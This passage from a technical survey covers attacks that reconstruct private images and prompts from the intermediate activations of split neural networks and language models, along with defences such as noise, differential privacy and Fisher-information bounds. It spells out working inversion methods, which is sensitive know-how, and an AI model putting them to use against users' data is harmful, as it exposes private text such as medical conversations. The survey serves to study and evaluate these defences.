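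Leggio and colleagues retrained SARA against this defence and combined the defence with shuffling. On ViT-B/16 the SSIM stayed below 0.4 at every split point, and accuracy dropped only slightly, to between 78% and 81%. On MAE-B/16 the SSIM rose from 0.38 after the second layer to 0.50 after the eighth. Adding a simulated attacker that guesses positions kept MAE's SSIM below 0.4 with almost no loss of accuracy. On ViT-B/16 it lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points, and training became unstable at the deepest split. SARA's last stage is a plain inverse network trained with squared error, so an attack with a diffusion prior might recover more of the layout. The defence suits only tasks that can tolerate losing the layout, and Leggio and colleagues tested it only on classification.

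### Dividing the activations among servers or clients

A client can also avoid giving all its smashed data to one server. PrivDFS, a system by Liu, Wen and colleagues, runs one convolutional layer on the device and turns the output into three shares, one for each of three servers. To make each share hard to invert, the client blurs the activations locally, mixes the channels, adds noise, reorders the channels, and cuts the response maps into patches that it moves around and reassembles across channels. Each server runs its own ResNet-18 on its share, and the client combines the three results.

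A diffusion attacker with one share reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for ordinary split inference. An ordinary client would need to run 70 times as many operations to reach similar privacy by splitting deeper. The abstract reports no accuracy loss, but the results show that accuracy was 92.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.8% for the undefended network, and fell by half a percentage point on CelebA.

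In an ablation, removing the patch rearrangement raised the SSIM to 0.91 and the accuracy to 96.4%, so the rearrangement accounts for both the privacy and the loss of accuracy. Only dividing the channels among three servers gave an SSIM of 0.89, so the division hides little by itself.

The results also depend on how much data the attacker has. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker with the whole training set against a version of their scheme in which a secret key determines how the client rearranges the activations. In the example they show, an attacker who had trained with the right key reached an SSIM of 0.77, compared with 0.19 without it, so the protection depends on the key. A share that allows a reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.77 contains most of the picture, although Liu and colleagues argue that a single share is useless because one branch on its own classifies at the level of chance.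 Giving different users different keys reduces accuracy, to 85.0% with 16 keys. The scheme also assumes that fewer than half of the servers cooperate with each other, which a user cannot check.

*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) averages the activations of several clients during training. Each client first adds random noise to its raw images. A parameter server, which also averages the clients' weights, then puts the clients into groups of at least three and averages each group's activations. The training server receives only these averages, and each client predicts its own label from its group's shared result.

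With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise alone reduced the attacker's SSIM from 0.95 to 0.92, averaging alone reduced it to 0.75, and the two together reduced it to 0.55. The final model lost 2 to 2.5 points of accuracy. The evidence is thin for other networks. On ResNet-50, the attack had an SSIM of 0.07 with no defence, so that comparison can't show whether the defence works. Zaland and colleagues trained their inverse network on the activations of individual images, not on averages, so the attacker had not adapted to the defence. The parameter server receives each client's smashed data before averaging them, so the clients have to trust it.

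Liu and Xiong's Ensembler instead tries to mislead an attacker who builds a shadow model from the server's networks. The server runs several networks on the same activations, and the client secretly combines the results of only some of them, so the attacker will probably imitate the wrong client. This addresses only attackers who can't query the client. One who can, as Yang and colleagues assumed, doesn't need to work out which networks the client uses.

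### Limits that hold for every attack

A failed attack, like the GAN attack that Narra and colleagues relied on, doesn't show that activations are safe to send. Liu and Xiong's reconstructions from a VGG-16 became unrecognisable once the client held more than about six layers, but they warn against treating this as a guarantee, because they used a standard inverse network and stronger generators exist. To rule out every attack, a defender needs a mathematical bound, and such bounds generally require the client to add noise.

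Differential privacy provides one kind. Write *M*(x) for the noisy activations of a photograph *x*. The client's noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of photographs x and x′ and every set *S* of possible activations,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 2 and a tiny δ, no activations can be more than about 7.4 times as likely under one photograph as under another. Later computation can't weaken the guarantee, so it holds against any inverse network or diffusion model. For normally distributed noise, the standard recipe sets the variance to

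σ² = 2s² · ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

where *s* is the sensitivity, the furthest that the activations can move when one input replaces another.

The guarantee conflicts with the server's task, which is to tell photographs apart. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, trained a small classifier on MNIST with five clients. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 73% when every client added noise for ε = 2. When only one client added noise, its accuracy was 66.3% and the others' was 98.8%, because the server's layers had learned mostly from clean activations. They also found that noise at the split point gives a better balance between privacy and accuracy than noise on the raw image, which hides more but reduces accuracy much more.

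Even 73% is too high for a guarantee that covers whole images. If ε = 2 held for every pair of images, no classifier could be right more than 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or about 45%, of the time on ten equally common digits. The noise in the experiment was therefore probably scaled to a smaller change than swapping one image for another, such as a change in a single activation. *Guarding the Middle* raises the same question. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an ε in the thousands for a whole CIFAR-10 image, which guarantees almost no privacy. *Shredder* describes its Laplace noise as commensurate with differential privacy, but Laplace noise gives that guarantee only if its scale matches the sensitivity.

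*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng et al., 2023) bounds the reconstruction error directly. Fisher information measures how sharply the noisy activations respond to a small change in the input. If a client multiplies a single pixel by 5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker can divide by 5, leaving an error of about 0.1. The Fisher information is 5²/0.5² = 100, and its inverse, 0.01, is the square of that error.

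For an image of *d* pixel values, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the client's activations with respect to the pixels, and let the noise have variance σ². The paper's measure, diagonal Fisher information leakage or dFIL, is the average information per pixel:

dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · σ²)

By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the mean squared error of any unbiased attack is then at least 1/dFIL. An attack is unbiased if its reconstructions, averaged over the noise, equal the true image. A client can compute this bound for each photograph before sending anything.

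An attack with an image prior is not unbiased, however. An attacker who always guesses a grey square has a moderate error however large the noise is, so 1/dFIL can't be a limit for everyone. A version of the inequality that covers all attackers adds a term for what they know beforehand:

average error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + information in the prior)

The new term is large when the possible images closely resemble each other, as aligned faces do. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of photographs, so the defender has to estimate the term, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound look safer than it is.

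If the client adds no noise, dFIL is infinite and the bound is zero. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for plain NoPeek, ResSFL or DISCO, even where their layers destroy information. It also applies only to the average pixel error, not to what a server could learn about the scene.

Averaging over pixels can also hide information missing from the activations. In the two-pixel network that outputs only a sum, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a dFIL of 100, so the bound allows a typical error as low as 0.1. The true error can be much larger, because the sum contains no information about the difference between the pixels. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) has a separate term for directions in which moving an image never changes the client's output, whatever the image. No attack's result can depend on where the true image lies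 along such a direction. The term is zero when there are no such directions. ReLU makes them rarer than they first appear, because a change that it blocks for one photograph may affect the output for another.

Both kinds of guarantee also weaken each time the client sends the same image. Fisher information adds up over independent transmissions, so 100 copies of one photograph, each with fresh noise, carry 100 times the information of one. The smallest possible typical error for an unbiased attack then falls tenfold. A fixed camera that sends nearly the same scene every second would gradually lose its protection. It could reuse the same noise for the same scene, but it would have to recognise when the scene had changed.

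## 2020 to 2026: applying image inversion methods to text

An attack such as rMLE improves its guess by making individual pixels slightly lighter or darker. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually this way, but the client replaces each one with its vector from the embedding matrix, and every operation after that is as smooth as in an image network. An attacker who knows the client's weights can adjust these vectors by gradient descent until the hidden states match the smashed data, then round each vector to the nearest one in the embedding matrix, a step that has no equivalent in image attacks.

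### What rounding changes

Rounding to the nearest token vector can remove an error completely, but it can also produce the wrong word. Suppose token vectors had only two numbers, with "positive" at (1.0, 0.2) and "negative" at (0.9, 0.4), and the user wrote "The biopsy was positive." If the search ends at (0.96, 0.27), it is about 0.08 from the right vector, and rounding returns "positive". If it ends at (0.94, 0.32), it is about 0.13 away and closer to "negative", so rounding gives the attacker the opposite diagnosis. In an image, either error would only make a pixel slightly the wrong shade.

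Nearby vectors often belong to related words, so an attack can return a related word instead of the original. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) report that their attack returned "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend"; the vector for "friend" was only the third closest. In another prompt, the attack returned "två017" for the date "2/2/2017" ("två" is Swedish for "two").

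Total variation has no counterpart for text, because neighbouring words rarely have similar vectors, but the vocabulary rules out many more candidates. In the two-pixel example, infinitely many pairs of brightnesses add up to 1.0. If the inputs must instead be tokens with the values 0.9 ("New"), 0.1 ("York") or 0.3 ("the"), only "New York" and "York New" add up to 1.0. A language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it, would give "New York" the higher probability. It can therefore serve as a prior for text, as an image generator does for pictures. It helps least with names and numbers, which are hard to predict and often the most private part of a text.

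### One vector for a whole text

The first attacks of this kind on language models started from a sentence embedding, a single vector that summarises a whole text. In 2020 Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan let the input at each position be a mixture of every token in the vocabulary:

v = sum over tokens t of softmax(s)_t · E(t)

Here E(t) is the vector of token *t*, and *s* is a list of scores, one for each token. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores until the model's output matches the target, and the attacker then takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

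This method fails on large models. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from the hidden states of Llama-7B, it recovered 0.4% of the tokens after four layers and none after eight. The paper attributes much of this failure to the softmax. Changing a token's score changes the mixture in proportion to that token's weight. If 32,000 tokens start with equal weights, each weight is 1/32,000, so the gradients nearly vanish. *Input Reconstruction Attack against Vertical Federated Large Language Models* (Zheng, 2023) gives a second reason, which is that there are far more scores than numbers in the vector. Infinitely many mixtures therefore produce the same vector, and most of them don't point to any single word.

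Vec2Text, which John Morris and colleagues published in 2023, trains a network instead and needs only queries. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. One model learns to write a text from its embedding, and a corrector then learns to revise that draft so that its embedding matches the original. Vec2Text therefore combines an inverse network with the comparison that a search makes at every step.

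Later work on hidden states also improved attacks on sentence embeddings. Qu and colleagues tested their 2025 method on Song and Raghunathan's task and reported an F1 score of 95.4%, compared with 49.7% for the original method. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered, and ignores their order. A split language model exposes more than a sentence embedding does because the smashed data it sends contain one vector per token, while a sentence embedding has a fixed size.

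### Recovering a prompt from word probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, much as AlexNet's FC8 layer gives every class a score. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues trained an inverse network to recover the prompt from these probabilities.

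They first had to compress the probabilities, since a single step can produce more than 100,000 of them. Let *h* be the model's final hidden state and w_i the stored weights for token *i*. Then

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Softmax divides every token's value by the same total. Subtracting one log probability from another cancels that total, so each difference is a linear function of *h*. If *h* has 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 such differences contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277. Nazir and colleagues choose the tokens at random, so nearly all of them are unlikely next words. Dosovitskiy and Brox had similarly found that most of the information about a photograph lay in the small class scores.

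The inverse network is T5, a model that turns one text into another, trained on two million prompts. Its input is the compressed probabilities from several successive steps, because some parts of a prompt don't affect the answer until later steps. With one step, it recovered 24% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. With 64 steps, it recovered 51%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. It recovered 60% of requests for code from a dataset it had not been trained on, but only 13% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. On Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33% of the prompts similar to its training data.

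In a two-part split, the server runs the last layers and so computes these probabilities. In a U-shaped split, the client computes them, but the server still receives hidden states for every token.

### Searching for the text behind hidden states

Zheng dropped the mixture of tokens and adjusted the input vectors directly, starting from the word "hello" repeated once for each token in the text. After at most 1,000 steps of gradient descent, the attack rounds each vector to the most similar token vector. It uses no language model or other prior. On ChatGLM-6B, split after layer 10, this recovered nearly 100% of tokens at every length tested. With the split after layer 20, which puts about two thirds of the model on the client, accuracy was highest for texts of 50 to 500 tokens and fell to about 30% at around 1,000 tokens. More steps might have raised that figure. Zheng reports that the attack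 takes about a second per sentence.

Zheng attributes the attack's success to hidden states having the same size at every layer, which gives the attacker as many equations as unknowns. A network that narrowed with depth, as many image classifiers do, would give the attacker fewer equations.

Qu and colleagues attacked a much deeper split. They had in mind systems such as Petals, in which strangers' computers each run a few consecutive layers of a large model and every participant after the first receives smashed data. They modelled their prior on He and colleagues' use of total variation to reject images that look like static. In text, the search needs to reject vectors that don't belong to any token, so they minimise

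‖F(v) − z‖² + λ · sum over positions i of [ min over tokens t of ‖v_i − E(t)‖² ]

*F* stands for all the layers before the attacker's, *z* for the smashed data and *v* for the candidate vectors. The second term is the distance from each vector to the nearest real token.

The attack also replaces plain rounding with a comparison of likely words. Working from left to right, it lists the ten tokens nearest to the vector that the search found and the ten that a smaller model, Llama-7B, predicts are most likely to come next. It runs each candidate through the client's layers and keeps the one whose hidden state best matches the observed activations. Because the language model only adds candidates, a common word should replace a rare one only when the rare one is missing from the list. A guided diffusion model, by contrast, can override weak evidence about a rare colour.

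The table shows how much each part contributed on airline reviews. The attacker held the last quarter of Llama-65B and had to invert 60 layers. An entity (a name or other key noun) counts only if every token in it is correct.

| Search | Choice of tokens | Tokens recovered | Entities recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | Nearest vector | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| With distance to real tokens | Nearest vector | 54.9% | 19.0% |
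| Activations only | Compare candidates | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| With distance to real tokens | Compare candidates | 88.4% | 66.1% |

The best older method, a trained text generator, recovered 22.8% of the tokens. Qu and colleagues say that such generators receive the activations only at the start, so their output drifts from the original as the text gets longer. Depth made little difference to the new attack, which recovered 93.2% of the tokens after 16 layers and 87.5% after 64.

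The errors are spread unevenly. One review began "I was on JP650 the evening departure to Istanbul on 28th August". The attack garbled that sentence, turning the flight number into "pp250" and the date into "8th August". It then got the first word of the next sentence wrong and recovered the rest of the review exactly, so an attacker would have the reviewer's account of the flight but not know which flight it was.

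Dong and colleagues tried to recover long prompts from deep layers without using a language model. Their first attack adjusts the vectors directly, as Zheng's does. It worked well at shallow layers, but after eight of Llama 2's 32 layers, the gradients reached about 10¹² and the search became unstable. Their second attack, token basis selection, builds each vector from 4,096 fixed directions and limits how much of each it can use, which keeps the gradients small. They tested both attacks on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens.

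| Attack | Split after layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2% |
| Direct search | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9% |
| Token basis selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| Token basis selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| Token basis selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| Token basis selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0% |

The F1 score is higher after layer 24 than after layer 16. The model computes layer 24's output from layer 16's, so layer 24's output can't contain more information about the prompt. The lower score at layer 16 must come from the search, which stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 but kept improving until about 30,000 at layer 24.

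The attack also worked on far longer texts. With Llama-3-8B split after layer 16, halfway through the model, the best settings gave average F1 scores of 97% and 98% on the longest prompts in two sets of medical conversations, and 92% and 95% on programming tasks. On the longest prompt, which had 4,112 tokens, the F1 score was 86.9%. The attack recovered none of the long Llama prompts exactly, but it did recover 64% of the long prompts in one set from Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model.

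### When the client has changed its weights

A white-box search needs the client's weights, which change when a company fine-tunes a public model on its own records. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to where it started, which they call the "not-too-far" property. The public weights are therefore still a good substitute for the private ones.

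Chen and colleagues studied a U-shaped split of LLaMA2-chat-7B in which the client holds the first two and last two of 32 transformer blocks. Their attack, BiSR, works during fine-tuning. It first drafts the text with an inverse network trained using the public weights, then improves the draft with a search that matches both the activations and the gradients that reach the server. These gradients contain more information about the input than they would in image classification, where the label is a single class. In language model fine-tuning, the label at each position is the next token of the same text, so the activations and the gradients constrain the same sentence.

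Qu and colleagues tested clients that had used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. Their attacker first recovers a text by assuming the added matrices are zero, then adjusts the matrices to fit that text better and repeats the process, for five rounds in all. On Guanaco-65B, a LoRA version of Llama, this recovered 85.4% of the tokens, only 3 points fewer than with the exact weights. UnSplit also alternates between adjusting the input and the weights, but it starts from random weights.

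Approximate weights helped Dong and colleagues much less. They trained Llama-3 to reproduce the activations of two related models, then ran their search using the imitations. On mental health conversations, the best F1 score was 43% for a medical version of Llama-3 and 31% for Llama 3.1. Their search doesn't test candidate tokens against the smashed data, so a small shift in a vector can make it select the wrong token.

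A trained inverse network did better when the attacker could query the client. Dong and colleagues trained T5 on 9,485 general prompts and their activations. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the F1 score was 91% on mental health conversations and 60% on programming tasks, which differed more from the training prompts. A version trained on two million examples exactly recovered 61% of short prompts similar to its training data from Llama 3.1, a higher rate than the white-box search achieved on Llama 2. The search leaves stray characters and foreign words, which an attacker can spot, while the inverse network produces fluent text but sometimes omits whole sentences without any sign of where.

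RevertLM, the attack by Shu and colleagues, also uses a trained network. Its first module turns the client's hidden states into something closer to ordinary text embeddings, and GPT2-XL then generates the text. Shu and colleagues report "attack scores" of 38% to 75% in different scenarios, an improvement of more than 60% on earlier work. These scores aren't directly comparable with token accuracy. From block 20, the attack recovered one sentence about building boats word for word, but it turned "deep sea or fresh water ?" into "water borne or deep sea?".

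They also estimated how much information about the input survives at each depth. The estimate rose around the tenth block and then declined gradually. The method groups activations into bins, so a decline may mean only that the activations for different inputs have moved closer together, not that the information is gone.

### Reconstructing the response as well

In a U-shaped split, the client runs the last layers, which choose each word, to hide the answer from the server. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) describes two ways the answer still leaks. First, the server sends the client the hidden states that those layers use to pick the next word, and the server's operator can run the public version of the layers on them. Second, the client has to feed each new word back through its first layers to get the next one, so the smashed data soon cover the response as well as the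 prompt.

Their attack, PIDI, uses the public last layers to draft the response and an inverse network, trained on only 50 examples, to draft the prompt. A search then refines both drafts in patches of 50 tokens. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the attacker can solve the first patch alone, freeze it and move to the next. A final search adjusts all the patches together. With one-token patches, the patch-by-patch search would be close to the token-by-token matching in other recent attacks.

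The table gives the results on Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions. The score is the average of the BLEU scores for the prompt and the response. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. An attack that recovered the response perfectly but none of the prompt would score about 0.5.

| Attack | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
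| Plain search | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| BiSR without gradients | 0.483 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| PIDI's drafts only | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.740 |
| PIDI's drafts, searched all at once | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| PIDI in full | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.985 |

Gu and colleagues had to leave out BiSR's gradient stage because there are no gradients during inference, so its scores here don't measure its performance during fine-tuning. The plain search failed almost completely, although the public weights were close to the client's. Starting the search from a good draft raised the score to about 0.8, so the starting point matters a great deal for long texts. Searching in patches helped most on long texts, but for Llama3.2-3B on medical questions it scored slightly lower than searching the whole text at once, at 0.901 against 0.925.

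### Noise and trained defences

Adding noise to the hidden states damaged the language model before it stopped the attacks. When Zheng added Gaussian noise to ChatGLM-6B's hidden states, the model's question-answering accuracy fell sharply at a standard deviation of 5 and reached zero at 15. With the split after layer 20, the attack still recovered about half the tokens when the model could answer almost no questions correctly. Zheng notes that noise had worked better against Vec2Text, where it reduced the attack's success more than the embedding's usefulness.

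Qu and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-65B. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, their attack recovered 87.7% of the tokens. At 1.0 it still recovered 79.5%, and the perplexity of the generated text (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it) rose to 14.2. Rounding the activations to 8 bits barely affected the attack. Rounding to 4 bits greatly reduced the attack's accuracy but raised the perplexity to 28.3. Encrypting the computation would prevent the attack but is too slow for a model of this size.

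Dong and colleagues tested their trained inverse network on Llama-3-8B, split after layer 16. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25%.

- Dropout: setting 70% or more of the activations to zero brought the exam score close to guessing. The reconstructions still had a similarity in meaning above 70 out of 100. An older attack that recovered none of the right tokens had scored 44, so 70 suggests that some of the meaning survived, not the exact wording.
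- Noise on the input vectors: a standard deviation of 0.01 pushed the exam score below 40% and hardly affected the attack. At 0.05 the attack failed, but so did the model.
- Laplace noise on the hidden states: at ε = 5,000 the model lost a little accuracy and the attack worked as well as before. So large an ε guarantees almost nothing, and the settings that hindered the attack made the model nearly useless.

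Their white-box search, token basis selection, by contrast recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest Laplace noise they tried. Qu and colleagues' search tolerated a different kind of noise much better, probably because it tests candidate tokens and the correct one often still fits best. A defender who had tested only against token basis selection could have concluded that a little noise was enough.

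Chen and colleagues report that BiSR could still reconstruct private text against three kinds of defence: adding noise to the token vectors and replacing each with the nearest real token, adding noise to the smashed data, and training the client's layers with NoPeek's distance correlation. BiSR's inverse network combines several specialised networks to cope with noise.

Gu and colleagues designed a defence, ADMI, to protect both ends of the split. During fine-tuning, it penalises information about the input that gets through a noisy bottleneck after the client's first layers. It also pushes the client's last layers away from their public version, so that an attacker can't use that version to read the response. A small extra network on the client passes undisturbed information from the first layers straight to the last ones, without sending it to the server. The table shows PIDI's score against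 each defence when Llama3-8B answers questions about finance. METEOR measures answer quality by comparing the answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

| Defence | Answer quality | PIDI's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.883 |
| Differentially private noise | 0.533 | 0.850 |
| Setting part of the activations to zero | 0.527 | 0.649 |
| Replacing words in the prompt (SanText) | 0.431 | 0.805 |
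| Moving the client's layers away from the public weights (DualGuard) | 0.510 | 0.446 |
| Information penalty alone | 0.497 | 0.023 |
| ADMI | 0.515 | 0.014 |

ADMI did less well on Dolly, where PIDI still scored 0.27 against Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B's answer quality fell from 0.220 to 0.155. PIDI relies on the public weights, which ADMI deliberately makes less useful. Yang and colleagues' distiller recovered much of what similar defences had hidden in images, and an attacker who could query the client might do the same against ADMI.

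### Why Yao and Li found little leakage

Yao and Li's *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that an honest-but-curious server can't reconstruct the text in most situations. Their server knows the public weights but not the changes from fine-tuning. They adapted UnSplit to text by starting from the public weights, alternately adjusting the input vectors and the weights, and rounding the vectors to tokens. The client held the embedding matrix and one transformer layer, and the texts were Wikipedia articles cut to 1,024 tokens. The table shows the share of tokens recovered at the first training step, before the client had changed its weights, and at the second.

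| Model | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 0.4% |
| OPT | 43.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 | 36.1% | 0.9% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 29.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 11.7% | 1.2% |

The attacker's knowledge of the weights doesn't explain these results. At the first step, the server had the exact weights and only one transformer layer to invert, but recovered just 20% of Llama 3's tokens. Dong and colleagues inverted two layers of Llama 2 and recovered more than half of their short prompts exactly. With the optimiser and learning rate that Yao and Li used, the first update changes each weight by only about 0.000005, and Qu and colleagues recovered 85% of tokens even after the model's fine-tuning was complete.

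The attack itself may have caused the collapse at the second step. From then on, the server no longer has the client's exact weights, so the attack adjusts its own copy with a learning rate of 0.001, 200 times the client's. Over thousands of adjustments, this copy can move much further from the client's weights than the public weights were. Yao and Li also tried a learning rate of 0.0001, 20 times the client's, but they don't report results for the simpler attack of keeping the public weights fixed.

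The attack is harder during training than during inference in one respect. Many language models use dropout in training, and the server can't know which activations dropout has set to zero. When Yao and Li turned dropout off, accuracy at the second step rose above 80% for GPT-2 and above 50% for OPT. Turning it off made little difference at the first step, so dropout seems to hinder the attack mainly when the attacker is also searching for the weights, which the search may change to account for the randomness. A client in split inference normally runs without dropout, so it doesn't get this protection.

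Yao and Li also blame layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state. They believe it stores statistics from earlier training data that the server lacks, but standard layer normalisation calculates its mean and variance afresh from each hidden state and stores neither. To support their explanation, they report that accuracy rose when they let the server's copy process the private data in the first step, but this must have helped the attacker in some other way.

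Text length explains much of the rest. When Yao and Li repeated the second-step attack on GPT-2 with shorter texts, it recovered more than 80% of tokens at lengths up to 128 and fewer than 1% at 256. They conclude that text is harder to reconstruct than images because its input has more dimensions. However, Gu and colleagues' plain search failed in much the same way, and they fixed it by starting from a draft and working in patches. Dong and colleagues recovered prompts thousands of tokens long by making smaller adjustments over tens of thousands of steps.

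Yao and Li excluded inverse networks because, they argue, an attacker needs private text of the same kind to train one, and privacy has already failed if the attacker has that text. The poor results on code show that similar text does help. But Dong and colleagues reconstructed medical conversations after training on general prompts, and Gu and colleagues needed only 50 examples from a similar source. BiSR starts with an inverse network and attacks the same setting that Yao and Li studied, fine-tuning with an honest-but-curious server that knows the public weights.

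The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the method. Yao and Li recommend that clients run the first training step on public text, because their attack works only on that step. This precaution would not stop an attacker who uses an inverse network or keeps the public weights fixed.

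## 2025 to 2026: recovering exact text by testing one token at a time

Most attacks on hidden states adjust vectors and then turn them into tokens. An attacker who knows the client's weights can instead test tokens directly, because the hidden state at position *t* in a causal (left-to-right) language model depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. The first state therefore depends only on the first token.

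*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced an attack called vocabulary matching. Suppose the client sends the hidden states for "The biopsy was positive." The attacker runs every entry in the vocabulary through the client's layers as a one-token text, compares the results with the first observed state and keeps the entry that matches, "The". The attacker then runs "The" followed by every entry and compares the second states. Each match recovers one more token, and later tokens can't change an earlier match. Qu and colleagues' attack has a similar step but tests at most 20 likely tokens at each position.

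GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An attacker who tests one token at a time needs at most 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 trials to recover a ten-token text. Testing whole texts instead could take up to 50,257¹⁰ trials, or about 10⁴⁷. An eleventh token adds at most 50,257 trials to the token-by-token search but multiplies the number of possible whole texts by 50,257.

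This doesn't work for images, because there is no first position to start from. In a vision transformer, every patch usually depends on every other patch from the first layer, and in a convolution, each activation depends on neighbours on all sides. There are also too many possible image pieces to test. After a single 3 by 3 convolution, each activation depends on only 27 numbers, but if each number has 256 possible values, there are about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Language models that process text in both directions have a vocabulary small enough to test, but they also have no first position to start from.

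### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Vocabulary matching works only if different tokens produce different states. This is not obvious, because some steps in a transformer merge different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, gives practically the same output for a vector and for twice that vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole almost surely keeps prompts apart. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt *s*, in a model with weights θ. If θ₀ is a random starting point and θ_T the weights after *T* steps of training, then with probability one

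s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The proof has three steps:

1. Collisions are exceptional among all possible weights. For two prompts, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², which is zero exactly when they share a state. The model's operations are real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives their exact value, and so *h* is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. To rule out "everywhere", Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, they silence the layers, so that the state is just that token's vector plus its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they point one attention head at the first difference.
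2. A random starting point avoids the exceptions. Standard methods draw the weights from a continuous distribution, which lands on a set with no volume with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have no volume.
3. Training does not lead back to them. A step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where *L* is the training loss. This map can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any, so the exceptions still have probability zero after any finite number of steps.

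For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, and prompt A produces the state 2θ while prompt B produces θ². The two states are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 2, and a random draw from a normal distribution almost never gives either value.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner at zero. It also assumes randomly initialised weights and ordinary gradient descent, on all the data or in batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few levels, breaks the smoothness. A designer can also force collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result for training to Adam, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision arithmetic. Both are routine in training large models, so the evidence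 for those models has to come from tests.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in the six models they tested. The table gives the smallest distance in each of four models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
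|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. The tests still cover only a tiny sample of all possible prompts, so they can't show how close the closest pair overall would be.

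The theorem guarantees that the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but it gives no quick way to find that prompt. An attacker with only this state would again have 10⁴⁷ candidates to search, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at every position, which a client in split inference normally sends. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to next-word probabilities, which Nazir and colleagues' inverse network takes as its input.

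### Testing fewer candidates

Half a million trials is feasible but slow. SIPIT reduces the number by using gradients to choose which tokens to test first. At each position, it adjusts a vector to bring its hidden state closer to the observed one, rounds the vector to the nearest token and tests that token. If the token doesn't match, SIPIT excludes it and tries another. In the worst case it tests the whole vocabulary at every position, so it is guaranteed to recover the text from exact states, and the gradients affect only its speed.

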